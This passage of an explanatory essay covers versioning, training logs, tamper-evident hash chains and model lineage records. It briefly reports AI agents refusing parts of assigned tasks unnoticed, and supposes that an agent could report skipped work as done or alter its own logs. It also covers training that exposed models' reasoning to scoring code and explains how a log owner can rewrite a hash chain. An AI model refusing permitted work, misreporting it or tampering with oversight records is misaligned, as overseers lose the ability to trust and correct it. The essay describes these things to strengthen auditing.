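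On Hugging Face, however, these labels are names of Git branches, which a repository's owner can rename, move or delete. In *Stage clarifications*, Neelectric, a user of an OLMo 2 model, found several labels without their stage prefix and seven steps apparently missing from the sequence. An Ai2 developer replied that the institute was already correcting the names and that no strict rule required a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Anyone who had cited an old label in a paper would then have had to work out its new name. Because checkpoints didn't have to be evenly spaced, a gap in the sequence isn't evidence of deletion, though a missing number in a list of document versions might be. Ai2 states on the model card for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct that it released only the last few checkpoints because of a technical problem with saving them. Without that note, outsiders would have had to guess why the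 earlier ones were missing.

The same label can refer to two different sets of weights. Ai2 reran the early training of a small OLMo 2 model from the original initial weights to provide more frequent checkpoints. On the *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* page, Ai2 warns that the new checkpoints aren't identical to the originals because training doesn't repeat exactly. The original and rerun repositories both contain a checkpoint labelled `stage1-step10000-tokens21B`. A record that gave only this label would fail the identity test, but adding a file hash would fix that.

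### Fixed names and moving names

Customers usually access commercial models through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. They don't have the weights, so they can't hash them and have to rely on the model name in the request. Some names are snapshots, which always refer to the same weights, while others are aliases, which the provider can point at new weights at any time.

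Cesarano and Monperrus consider this the weakest point in the versioning of AI systems. They argue that a provider can silently replace a model, and that customers can then restore their own prompts and filters but not the model those were built for. Their example is a widely cited measurement in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent over three months, with "no version selector to roll back to". The quoted claim is overstated, since OpenAI already offered API customers dated GPT-4 snapshots in 2023. The large providers' current policies address more of the criticism, but not all of it.

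Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID will never change, and that any update will have a new ID. But not every model name is a fixed ID. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, a snapshot had a date in its name, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the latest snapshot. According to an earlier version of its *Models overview*, Anthropic typically moved aliases within a week of a new release. From 4.6 onwards, the short name refers to a single snapshot, so a log entry that reads `claude-sonnet-4-6` identifies one set of weights. An entry that reads `claude-sonnet-4-5` does so only if the reader also knows which snapshot the alias pointed to that day.

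OpenAI's names need similar care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page describes snapshots as a way to lock in a specific model version, and lists only one, `gpt-6-astra`, with no date. The page doesn't specify whether that name would move to a second snapshot if OpenAI issued one. OpenAI also uses "snapshot" for `chat-latest`, which points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that this name moved on 6 August 2026, and OpenAI moved it again on 7 October. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

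An investigator needs those dated entries because an alias is traceable only if someone keeps a history of where it pointed. Such entries haven't always been easy to find. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when `gpt-4o` began pointing to a particular snapshot, and one reply listed the current pairings without dates. Responding to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026, another developer complained that the notice listed the alias `gpt-4-turbo` for shutdown but not the snapshot behind it, so readers couldn't tell whether the model itself was going away.

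A fixed name also gives access to a model only until the provider retires it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. The snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. After that, the name in a customer's old logs will still identify the right weights, but outsiders will no longer be able to test them through the standard API.

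Even during that life, the name covers only part of the served model. Anthropic keeps the weights constant under a given ID but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which selects each piece of the answer from the model's probabilities. It tells customers that such a change is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. If a model refused a dangerous request in March and answered it in June under the same ID, the weights would be the same on both dates, and the cause might be a changed classifier for which the customer has no version number.

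### Parts that only work together

Cesarano and Monperrus define versioning as more than naming: an operator should be able to identify, rebuild and return to any past configuration of a whole system. They find that AI systems lack the records this requires because many dependencies between their parts are undocumented. For instance, if an engineer loads an adapter onto a slightly newer version of its base model, the software may run without error but produce worse or less safe answers. Recording the hash of the base model's manifest in the adapter's manifest would let the software reject the wrong base model.

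File hashes can fail to show that a model was quantized. Ai2's instructions for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct show how to load the model at lower precision by adding one setting, `load_in_8bit=True`. The software downloads the ordinary files and compresses the weights in memory. Every stored file still matches its published hash and the repository name stays the same, but the model runs with different weights. The program that runs a model can also change its results slightly, depending on how it does calculations on a particular chip. A record of what answered a user therefore has to include the loading settings and the version of that program.

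Ordinary software projects handle such dependencies with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every component. Cesarano and Monperrus propose an equivalent for AI systems that would cover the model, adapters, prompts and search indexes, and record which versions belong together. A company that runs open weights on its own machines could probably do this with existing tools, since it can hash every item and keep copies.

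A lockfile can't do as much when another company holds the weights. The customer can record a model ID, but only the provider can keep it working and pointing to the same model. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts in which the provider agrees to versioning terms and ties each snapshot to a cryptographic fingerprint. A provider could publish the hash of a manifest beside every model ID today without revealing the weights. An investigator who later gained access to the stored files could use the hash to confirm that they were the ones the provider had identified at release, but not that the servers had used them to answer a particular request.

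## Logging a training run and the decisions around it

An investigator would still need the training log to learn how the weights were produced, even if the provider published a fingerprint beside every model ID.

The archivists' minimum for a log entry (action, user and time) is often enough for a document because the version history holds the text. A checkpoint doesn't contain the data or the full settings that produced it, so the log has to record them.

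### What the log must hold

The table applies the archivists' minimum to one training run and lists what a developer would have to add.

| Item | What action, user and time would cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Who launched the program, and when | The exact commit, and any edits nobody had committed |
| Data versions | Which account loaded the data, and when | The hash of each dataset, its sources and how staff filtered it |
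| Data order | Usually nothing | The position in the data at each checkpoint, and the mixture used |
| Settings | Who started the job | The values, including any that change on a schedule |
| Random seeds | Usually nothing | Every seed, since one may set the starting weights and another the data order |
| Hardware and software | When the job got its machines | Chip type and number, how the chips shared the work, and package versions |
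| Restarts | When the job stopped and resumed | The checkpoint it resumed from, and any data it skipped or repeated |
| Manual interventions | Who changed a setting, and when | The old value, the new value and the reason |
| Evaluations | Which account ran a test, and when | The checkpoint's hash, the test version and the score |
| Approvals | Who approved, and when | Which checkpoint, for what use and on what evidence |
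| Waivers | Who granted an exception, and when | Which rule it suspended, why and until what date |

It is hard to record exactly which data a training run used, because the data can change without any change to the training code. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a supplier that alters its cleaning procedures. Even a new rule for retrying failed downloads can change a dataset's contents. Cesarano and Monperrus also describe the metadata that collection software should produce, including the source and time of collection, and note that gaps in it limit how far back the data can be traced. When people label the examples, the labels also depend on who those people were, which version of the instructions they followed and how the project settled disagreements.

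A training log needs to record the data the model saw, as well as the plan for that data. *SLAI T-Rex*, the DeepSeek-V4 project, sets out a schedule for its training mixture. The share of operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources, starts at 10 per cent and later rises to 40. Training moves to harder problem formats only once the model passes 85 per cent on a test of the current format. An investigator could work out the planned share at any step from the schedule, but would need a record of the run to tell when the harder problems began.

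A log that gave only the version of the main training program would miss most of the code that ran. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together could make up an AI system, and found that they depended on 11,508 other packages. A single training run would use fewer, since the 48 projects include tools for collecting data and serving models. It is easier to save the whole software environment as one image and log its hash than to list every package.

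Restarts can make a step number ambiguous. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and crashes at step 41,300. It resumes from step 41,000, so it performs 300 steps twice. If the software restores its place in the data, the second attempt uses the same batches. Otherwise, it may skip some examples or repeat others. If an engineer had saved an extra copy at step 41,200 before the crash, the run would have produced two sets of weights for that step, and only the later set would be an ancestor of the finished model. Numbering each attempt in the log would distinguish the two.

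Meta published an unusually frank logbook alongside OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that it released in 2022. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over about two months. When the training error began to rise uncontrollably, engineers lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a different optimizer, abandoned it, and moved to a newer version of a major software library partway through. The first day's configuration would show none of this. The logbook also often explains why engineers made their decisions, which automatic logs rarely capture, but it includes only what the engineers chose to write down.

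### Putting approvals in the same log

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian of Brown University propose a more systematic log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (January 2026). In one of their scenarios, a fictional bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which fine-tuned model was running, with which prompts, and who had approved it. In many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Trackers record settings and scores well, but often leave out who approved a change, on what conditions and why. The research review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* similarly found that few designs in the wider literature connect a model's history to the people accountable for it.

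Under the Brown design, entries come from software and from people. Small pieces of code attached to the training program, the deployment tools and the servers write an entry whenever something happens, such as the start of fine-tuning or the saving of a checkpoint. People write the entries for decisions, which have their own event types:

- An Approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the deployment of a model.
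- A RiskWaiver permits a departure from a standard control, within limits of time or scope.
- An Attestation is a statement about a matter such as licensing or whether an evaluation is complete.

Each decision record lists the decision's owner, the reason for it, the models or datasets it covers, any conditions, and the supporting documents. For example, Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards. A RiskWaiver could have recorded the checkpoint, the missing safeguards, the person who accepted their absence, and the date the exception ended.

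All events share a basic set of fields: an event ID, a time, the system, the actor, the event type, and IDs for the model, dataset and deployment. There is also a free-form field for details, a hash of the previous entry, a hash of the current one and an optional signature. An industry could add its own rules, such as requiring an Approval before any entry that records a completed deployment, so that software could find unapproved deployments automatically.

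The entries go into an append-only store, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. An auditor can filter the store by model or deployment to rebuild a timeline, or see what changed between two approved releases. If a company won't share its full log, it can publish a signed pointer to an entry, along with a few harmless fields such as the model version and a file hash. A customer could cite that pointer in its own log.

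Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small Python library to show that the idea works. Developers can add it to Hugging Face's standard training software with a few lines of code, and it logs the learning rate, batch size, seed and latest scores during training. A separate function registers datasets but doesn't require their content hashes. Managers can record approvals and waivers through a command-line tool that prompts them for the required fields. All the entries go into one text file.

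The library is a proof of concept for fine-tuning and deploying existing models. Ojewale and colleagues did not test it on frontier pretraining, and they describe its overhead as modest without measuring it. Some of the design would also need to change for a very large run. The shared fields include a model ID but no ID for the run or the attempt, so a restart would have to be recorded in the free-form details. One standard event marks the end of an epoch, a full pass over the dataset, but a large pretraining run may pass over much of its data only once.

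The written framework covers pretraining. It calls for records of the approval to start a large run, any exceptions made for particular data sources, and the decision to release. But it requires a training history only for "released checkpoints", which would leave out the early checkpoint and the internal research model in Anthropic's incidents.

### A hash chain with four events

The hashes in each entry are there to expose tampering. If $e_i$ is the content of event $i$ and $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the entry before it, then

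$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, e_i)$$

where $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256 and $\Vert$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every event up to that point.

SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy hash that multiplies the previous hash by 73, adds a number that stands for the event, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 100. A real log would hash the whole entry, including the actor and the time.

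| Event | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer starts a run on version 12 of a dataset | 12 | 73 × 100 + 12 = 7,312 | 312 |
| 2. Engineer restarts it at 50 per cent of the learning rate | 50 | 73 × 312 + 50 = 22,826 | 826 |
| 3. Test software records a safety score of 88 | 88 | 73 × 826 + 88 = 60,386 | 386 |
| 4. Manager waives the minimum score of 90 | 90 | 73 × 386 + 90 = 28,268 | 268 |

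Suppose someone later changes the score in event 3 from 88 to 95. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 393 for that entry instead of the stored 386, which reveals the edit. If the editor also replaces 386 with 393, the mismatch moves to event 4, whose hash should now be 779 but is still 268. To hide the change, the editor has to recalculate every later hash.

An owner who controls the whole log can still change the score, store 393 and 779 as the new hashes, and hand over a chain that passes every check. Deleting the latest entries is even easier. If the owner removes event 4, the remaining chain ends at 386 and is still consistent. By doing both, the owner can make it look as though the run scored 95 and never needed a waiver.

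Replaying a plain chain can't reveal entries missing from the end or a complete rebuild of the chain. Ojewale and colleagues are therefore wrong, for a plain chain, to write that an auditor can replay it to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Elsewhere they mention the remedy, which is to anchor the log to an outside timestamping or transparency service.

In the example, the owner would send the hash 268 to someone else right after event 4. A real hash would reveal nothing about the run, but the recipient could later demand a log that produces it. Neither the rebuilt chain nor the shortened one produces 268. If the owner had last sent a hash after event 2, the recipient would hold only 826, so the owner could still rewrite events 3 and 4. The longer the owner waits between sending hashes, the more recent history they can change unnoticed. Sending one every hour would take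 almost no effort, though it wouldn't show that the entries were true when someone wrote them.

### The cost of logging every update

In *AuditableLLM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a hash chain that records the training process in more detail. Each time the software updates the model, it hashes the change in the weights and adds that hash to the chain, with the time and a description of the update. Auditors can check that the chain is unbroken without access to the weights. If they have the weights from before and after an update, they can also recompute the change and check its hash against the log.

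The system was tested on a single workstation with an 8-gigabyte graphics card by fine-tuning a Llama model of about one billion weights to predict film ratings. Logging added 3.4 milliseconds per step and slowed training by 5.7 per cent. The model's accuracy changed by less than 0.2 per cent, and checking the log took under a second. These results are encouraging for small fine-tuning jobs.

The two timing figures are much weaker evidence about frontier training. They imply that an ordinary step took about 60 milliseconds, and the software updated only an adapter, which typically has under 1 per cent as many weights as the full model. Li and colleagues argue that the overhead of logging doesn't depend on the model's size, but their calculation assumes that each hash takes a fixed amount of time, when hashing more data takes longer. In full training of a model with a trillion weights, each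 step would produce about two terabytes of changes. Ten thousand processors, each hashing one gigabyte per second, would need about 0.2 seconds to hash them, and the system would also have to hold a copy of the old weights to compute the difference. A large developer could probably manage this, but it would be simpler to hash only the saved checkpoints and log the settings and data position for the steps in between.

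Li and colleagues assume that the developer runs the training as described but might later try to hide something. They acknowledge that their chain can't expose a developer who trains a model without any logging and then invents a complete history, with valid hashes, that leads to the finished weights. They suggest trusted timestamps or secure hardware as protection. Timestamps alone would help, because the developer would have to invent the false entries during the run, before it knew how the model would turn out.

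### Manifests from training to evaluation

*SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, presents a less secure design, but the institute's staff used it on real work at large scale. The larger of the project's two models has 1.6 trillion weights. The project didn't pretrain either model from scratch, so it too leaves the hardest case untested.

Its system follows a model through five stages, and each stage writes a manifest as soon as it finishes:

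1. Continued pretraining teaches the model about operations research from long documents. The manifest captures the configuration and where the job saved its checkpoints.
2. Fine-tuning starts from one of those checkpoints. The system links the two stages by checking whether the fine-tuning job loaded its weights from the folder where the earlier job saved them.
3. Conversion puts the weights into a standard format for use elsewhere. Its manifest names the training run, the checkpoint and the iteration.
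4. Deployment puts the model on a server. The launch software reads the conversion manifest from the weights folder and adds the server's address and the name the model goes by there.
5. Evaluation runs the tests. If staff supply the deployment manifest, the software attaches the whole history to the scores.

The project treats the server name and address as separate from the model's identity, so staff can serve new weights under an old name without making the record ambiguous.

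The system also grades the evidence for each link. "Exact manifest" means that the later stage read the earlier stage's manifest directly, "path match" means that two configuration files named the same folder, and "missing" means that there isn't enough information to establish the link. The project has reserved a fourth grade for links that staff might one day infer from logs. Document systems could usefully borrow this idea, since a plain link doesn't show how anyone established it.

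The grades also show a weakness in one of the project's results. On a test of whether the smaller model formulates problems correctly, fine-tuning alone raised the score from 34.26 to 48.73 per cent, while fine-tuning after continued pretraining raised it to 59.39 per cent. The project relies on a path match to credit the additional gain to a particular pretraining checkpoint. If someone had overwritten the folder between the two jobs, the paths would still match but the weights would be different. There is no sign that this happened, and recording the checkpoint's hash in both manifests would rule it out.

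The last link is optional. Without the deployment manifest, the evaluation still runs, but the system can't trace its scores to particular weights. Requiring the manifest before the tests start would be a small change. Staff can also register old runs from surviving configuration files. This is better than leaving them out, but under ISO's advice on prompt recording, these entries deserve less trust than entries made during the run. The manifests hold paths, software settings and links between stages, but the project's description of them includes nothing about approvals or waivers. A developer would need to add something like the Brown decision events to show who chose to deploy a model.

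### How much training did an error affect?

Run records have already helped Anthropic describe its own mistakes. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, the company disclosed an error in reinforcement learning. Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic tries to keep this text hidden from the code that scores the model's attempts. If the scoring code can see the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

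The error exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring code in about 8 per cent of training episodes. Anthropic narrowed the error down to three groups of tasks: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set in science and mathematics. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Figures like these would be hard to give without records that connect each episode to its task and its scoring code. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the error had changed the finished model, and the records were not enough to determine this.

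Nor did the records lead anyone to the error in time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that it went unnoticed across several models. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, suggests that reading 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring code received would probably have caught it. The arithmetic supports this. If 8 per cent of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one is

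$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 0.9998$$

The reader would also need to know what to look for, and someone would need to have kept the exact inputs, or at least a random sample of them. An entry showing which version of the scoring code ran and when would meet the archivists' minimum but would not reveal the fault.

Sampling often misses rare errors. A separate fault in Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. A check of 100 samples would have had at most about a 1 per cent chance of including an affected sample. For such errors, Redwood Research proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a finished attempt, scores it again and checks whether the score changes. A developer could run this test on every task before training on it and log the result.

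Anthropic reported further errors in an August risk report covering February to July, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report also disclosed a gap in a safety classifier that the company had overlooked for eleven months. According to a summary carried by the brokerage Webull, the scoring code for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had received the models' reasoning in at least 2.7 per cent of episodes. Anthropic gave only this lower bound, so readers can't tell how much more of the training the error affected. New controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1 per cent. Another bug, which Anthropic caught during training, caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag. A log of when the faulty data went in and when engineers fixed it would let a developer tell which saved checkpoints were trained on it.

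### Whose action is it when an AI agent does the work?

Most logging designs assume that the "user" field identifies a person or a simple program, which is becoming less true at the leading developers. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that, according to the company's securities filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, though a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

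Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to speed up a training program overnight. The agent rewrites the code that loads data, launches six short experiments and starts a longer run with the fastest version. Its new code also drops some of the training examples by mistake. If the agent used the engineer's account, the log lists the engineer as the author of the change, even though the engineer was asleep and had never seen it. If the agent used a shared account, the log doesn't identify anyone as the author.

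A better entry would separate the agent that acted from the person who answers for it. It would give:

- the agent's model ID and the session in which it worked
- the person who set the task, and the instructions they gave
- what the agent had permission to do
- anyone who reviewed the code or approved the run, and what they looked at
- a link to the transcript of the agent's work.

The Brown schema has a single "actor" field, which could hold the agent's ID. Its Approval events name a human owner, so a developer could require an Approval event before an agent starts any run above a certain size. For smaller runs, there is no standard field for the person the agent acted for, so that name would have to go in the free-form details, where people can easily forget to enter it.

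Someone still has to decide who is to blame. A reasonable rule is that the person who sets the task is responsible for what the agent does within its permissions, and whoever granted the permissions is responsible if they were too wide. The rule gets harder to apply as the volume of code grows. An engineer who signs off 45 times as much code as in 2024 can't be reading it with the same care, so a name in the approval field is weaker evidence than it used to be. The entry should therefore show what the reviewer looked at and for how long, so that an investigator can distinguish ten minutes spent on an automatic summary from a day spent reading the code.

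Agents can also cause trouble by leaving work undone. According to Webull's summary of the August report, Claude agents refused parts of a task, and the people in charge didn't notice until a manual review three days later. A log that records only the actions taken would not show what was left out. To catch this, the log would need to list the parts of each task when a person assigns it, then record whether the agent completed, refused or skipped each one.

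The agent should not be the only source for that list, since it could report a skipped part as done. Redwood warns that AI systems doing development work may miss faults like the exposed reasoning, and might try to undermine safety efforts. An agent with an engineer's access to the training code may well have access to the log too, especially if the log is a text file on the same machine. The system that runs the agent should therefore write the log entries itself, to storage the agent can't change, and deposit the hashes with an outsider through an account the agent can't use.

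## Tracing descent through fine-tunes, merges and distillation

A training run's log covers only that run. If the run started from another model's weights, an investigator also needs the log of the run that produced those weights, and perhaps the logs of several earlier runs, some of them at other companies.

A document's versions usually form a single line. In the SharePoint example, each draft of the contract replaced the one before it, so anyone could follow the version list back to the first draft. A model can have several parents and any number of children, so its history is a graph, a set of items joined by links that show which items were used to make which others.

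### Six models and five datasets

Suppose a company takes a base model and fine-tunes it twice, once on contracts and once on customer chats. It merges the two results, then distils the merged model into a small new one, using the merged model's answers to a large set of prompts. It then quantizes the small model to run on laptops. This example uses short names for readability, but a real record would identify each item by its content hash.

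| Item | Direct parents | How the company or its supplier made it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Web | Pretraining |
| Legal | Base, Contracts | Fine-tuning |
| Support | Base, Chats | Fine-tuning |
| Office | Legal, Support | Merging, 70 per cent Legal and 30 per cent Support |
| Answers | Office, Prompts | Office answers every prompt |
| Mini | Prompts, Answers | Distillation, from random starting weights |
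| Mini-4bit | Mini | Quantization |

To find all the ancestors of an item, software takes its direct parents, adds their parents, and continues until it finds nothing new. If $P(x)$ is the set of direct parents of item $x$, the set of all its ancestors is

$$A(x) = P(x) \cup \bigcup_{p \in P(x)} A(p)$$

For Mini-4bit, the search finds Mini, then Prompts and Answers, then Office, then Legal and Support, then Base, Contracts and Chats, and finally Web. All ten other items are its ancestors.

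A search for descendants follows the links the other way. Suppose a client discovers that Contracts includes its confidential documents and asks what they may have affected. The search finds Legal, Office, Answers, Mini and Mini-4bit. Support isn't among them because it descends only from Base and Chats. Answers is easy to overlook because it is a dataset, and an engineer who didn't know where it came from might train another model on it.

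These searches show which items could have influenced others, but not how strongly. For a merge, the arithmetic gives a partial answer. If $\Delta$ is the change that each round of fine-tuning made to the weights of Base, then

$$w_{\text{Office}} = 0.7\,w_{\text{Legal}} + 0.3\,w_{\text{Support}} = w_{\text{Base}} + 0.7\,\Delta_{\text{Legal}} + 0.3\,\Delta_{\text{Support}}$$

Base remains intact, while the changes due to Contracts shrink to 70 per cent of their original size. Their effect on the model's behaviour may not shrink in proportion, but an investigator would still want the record to include the percentages.

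There is no such formula for distillation. Mini contains none of Office's weights, and whatever it inherited came through the text in Answers. Some definitions of descent therefore leave distillation out. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose open models, counts a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights. That definition is reasonable for measuring the reuse of weights, but Mini would then appear to have no parent model, and the client's search would stop at Office.

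In distillation experiments on "subliminal learning", student models picked up a teacher's preferences from seemingly unrelated data, mainly when student and teacher shared a starting model. A distillation record should therefore name the student's starting weights as well as the teacher.

Real graphs are much larger. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from published reports. It records 2,778 distinct links among 1,161 items, with some ancestors nine steps away from the finished model. Ai2's OLMo 3 family alone had 681 items and 1,357 links. A second researcher checked a sample of 285 links and almost always agreed on their type, so the labels are fairly dependable. The totals are minimums, because the team used one document per item and could record only what developers had disclosed.

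Some links between models are accidental. According to Hong and colleagues, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up, because text generated by Claude 3 had got into its web training data. A list of parent models wouldn't have included this link, since nobody had chosen Claude 3 as a parent.

Hong and colleagues also found loops, such as a Llama 3.1 model that trained on its own output. A loop makes it impossible to tell which item came first. This one arises only because a single name covers several rounds of training. Giving each round's checkpoint its own hash removes the loop, because the record then shows that the first checkpoint produced the data and the second trained on it.

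### ISO 23081 and W3C PROV

Records managers already have a standard, ISO 23081, for metadata that links records to their context. A companion to ISO 15489, it describes records, agents (people, organisations or systems), business activities, and mandates (the laws and policies that govern the work). It also describes the relationships among them in their own right, so a record can have any number of typed links to other records, including more than one predecessor.

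The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model of provenance, in 2013. It has three main classes. An entity is a thing, such as a model or dataset, an activity is something that happens over time, such as a training run, and an agent bears responsibility for an activity or an entity. Slightly simplified, the merge in the example looks like this:

```
used(merge, Legal)
used(merge, Support)
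wasGeneratedBy(Office, merge)
wasDerivedFrom(Office, Legal)
wasDerivedFrom(Office, Support)
wasAssociatedWith(merge, engineer)
```

The derivation lines are needed because, under PROV, an activity's output isn't automatically derived from everything the activity used. For example, a training job may load a test set only to measure progress. Explicit derivation links allow the job's record to include the test set without making it an ancestor of the model.

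Both models can hold the whole example, with some additions:

| What the record must show | ISO 23081 | W3C PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Office has two parents | Two relationships between records | One activity that used two entities |
| The 70:30 proportions | Needs an added field | Needs an added attribute |
| An AI agent ran the merge for an engineer | A relationship between two agents | `actedOnBehalfOf` |
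| A company policy allowed the merge | A mandate | No class for rules; a "plan" is the closest |
| The company must delete Contracts in 2030 | An event plan | Can record the deletion afterwards, but has no retention schedule |

PROV suits the graph better than ISO 23081 because it separates each run from its inputs and outputs. It also links an AI agent to the person it acts for, a link the Brown University schema lacks. ISO 23081 is stronger on rules and future deletion, so a developer could use PROV for the links and ISO 23081 for those two areas.

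Neither standard has a vocabulary for different kinds of training. Hong and colleagues offer one with 13 types of link, including training data, data generation and distillation. Their "model adaptation" type covers fine-tuning, merging and quantization, which is too broad for the client's question. Fine-tuning on a new dataset adds that dataset as an ancestor, while quantization may not add any, so a provenance standard would have to record the two as separate types.

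### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, so that when someone discovers a flaw in one of them, users can quickly find out whether they are affected. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, noted as early as 2023 that SBOMs should also cover AI models and the data behind them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

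The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2025), accepts CycloneDX from version 1.6 and SPDX from version 3.0.1. CycloneDX treats a model as a component with a model card, where the developer can list datasets, and a "pedigree" section, which can name any number of ancestors. SPDX expresses each link as a separate statement, with types such as `trainedOn` and `descendantOf`, so it suits a graph better, while CycloneDX is more like an inventory. Neither CycloneDX 1.6 nor SPDX 3.0.1 has a dedicated link for merging or distillation, so a developer would need to put those details in notes or custom fields.

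SPDX also lets the author mark a set of links as complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness. An investigator could then distinguish a model with exactly two parents from one with at least two. A developer can still mark an incomplete list as complete, but that is a specific false statement for which others can hold it accountable.

Government agencies have published lists of the minimum a bill of materials should contain. The latest general list is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 with foreign partner agencies. It replaces a US list from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

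In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued additional elements for AI, which cover seven groups of information, including models, datasets and infrastructure. The elements for models include a hash, but lineage falls under "Model description", alongside capabilities and limitations. The company in the example could comply with a sentence such as "distilled from an internal model", which a person can read but software can't use to identify the parent. A separate field for the parent's hash would be more useful.

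The G7 list also has a general element for links between software components, including cases where one is "largely derived" from another. "Largely" is hard to apply to merges. Support contributes 30 per cent of the average in Office, and a developer might reasonably decide that this isn't enough for Office to count as largely derived from Support, but a client whose confidential chats were in Support's training data would disagree.

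The Working Group gives "known derivative models" as an example of lineage information, but a developer can list few or none on release day because derivatives may appear for years afterwards. The developer can record a model's parents at once, since they already exist. The practical way to find descendants is to collect every model's list of parents in one index and reverse the links.

### Do in-toto and SLSA allow only one parent?

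Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing frameworks for signed statements can't represent such graphs. They write that in-toto (the format *Attesting LLM Pipelines* uses) and SLSA (a related framework for securing software builds) model "single-parent, deterministic transformations".

The specifications don't support the first part of this claim. An in-toto record of a step lists its "materials" and its "products", and each list can have many entries. The `resolvedDependencies` field in SLSA's provenance format is also a list. A signed SLSA statement about Office could give the hashes of both Legal and Support as dependencies, and the 70:30 split as a parameter. Ordinary software needs such lists too, because a program usually depends on many packages.

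Neither format requires a step to give identical results when someone repeats it, so a signed statement can describe a training run that nobody could reproduce exactly.

Cesarano and Monperrus have a stronger objection, which is that nobody has agreed what the entries should mean. A list of inputs doesn't by itself distinguish a teacher from a dataset or a set of starting weights. Developers can add labels, but without a shared vocabulary one company's "teacher" may be another's "source model". SLSA also treats the completeness of the dependency list as best effort, so a statement that omits Support can still be valid. A standard on AI provenance should solve these problems, and it could do so within the existing formats.

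### Missing parents on Hugging Face

A model's page on Hugging Face has a field for its base model. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking model ancestry, points out that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. Several teams have measured how often uploaders fill it in.

The largest count, in *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026. Only 25.8 per cent had usable information about a base model. Even among the fifth of models with the most downloads, 54.3 per cent lacked it. Among models below the 40th percentile in downloads, the share lacking it was consistently above 88 per cent.

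Models trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare, account for few of the blank parent fields, since Lan and colleagues class 99.6 per cent of models on the site in 2025 as fine-tuned. An earlier survey, which *modelDNA* cites, found that more than 60 per cent of models had no documented parent. The field would be more informative if Hugging Face required an answer and accepted "none" and "undisclosed", because a blank could now mean either.

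Gaps add up over generations. If developers declared each link independently, at the 45.7 per cent rate of the most popular models, only about 4 per cent of four-link paths would be complete ($0.457^4 \approx 0.04$). The true figure may be higher, because careful developers probably build on well-documented models.

Some of the missing information is available elsewhere on the page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 test cases in which the correct parent was known and the structured field had been removed. A simple program that extracted model names from the written description found the right parent in 54.3 per cent of cases. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), which mapped descent on the site up to February 2026, combined several kinds of metadata because any one field could be incomplete.

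The labels that do exist seem to be mostly accurate. *Spanner* (2026) compared the weights of models with those of their declared parents and found that 2 of 101 labels were wrong. If the sample was representative, the true error rate is probably below 7 per cent. It also found a subtler mistake in eight related models, which named Qwen3-1.7B as their parent although their weights were much closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before further training. This would matter to an investigator, because data from the later training might have played no part in those eight models. Lan and colleagues are more pessimistic about the labels, since users often copy metadata from other repositories. On these figures, though, missing links are a far bigger problem than false ones.

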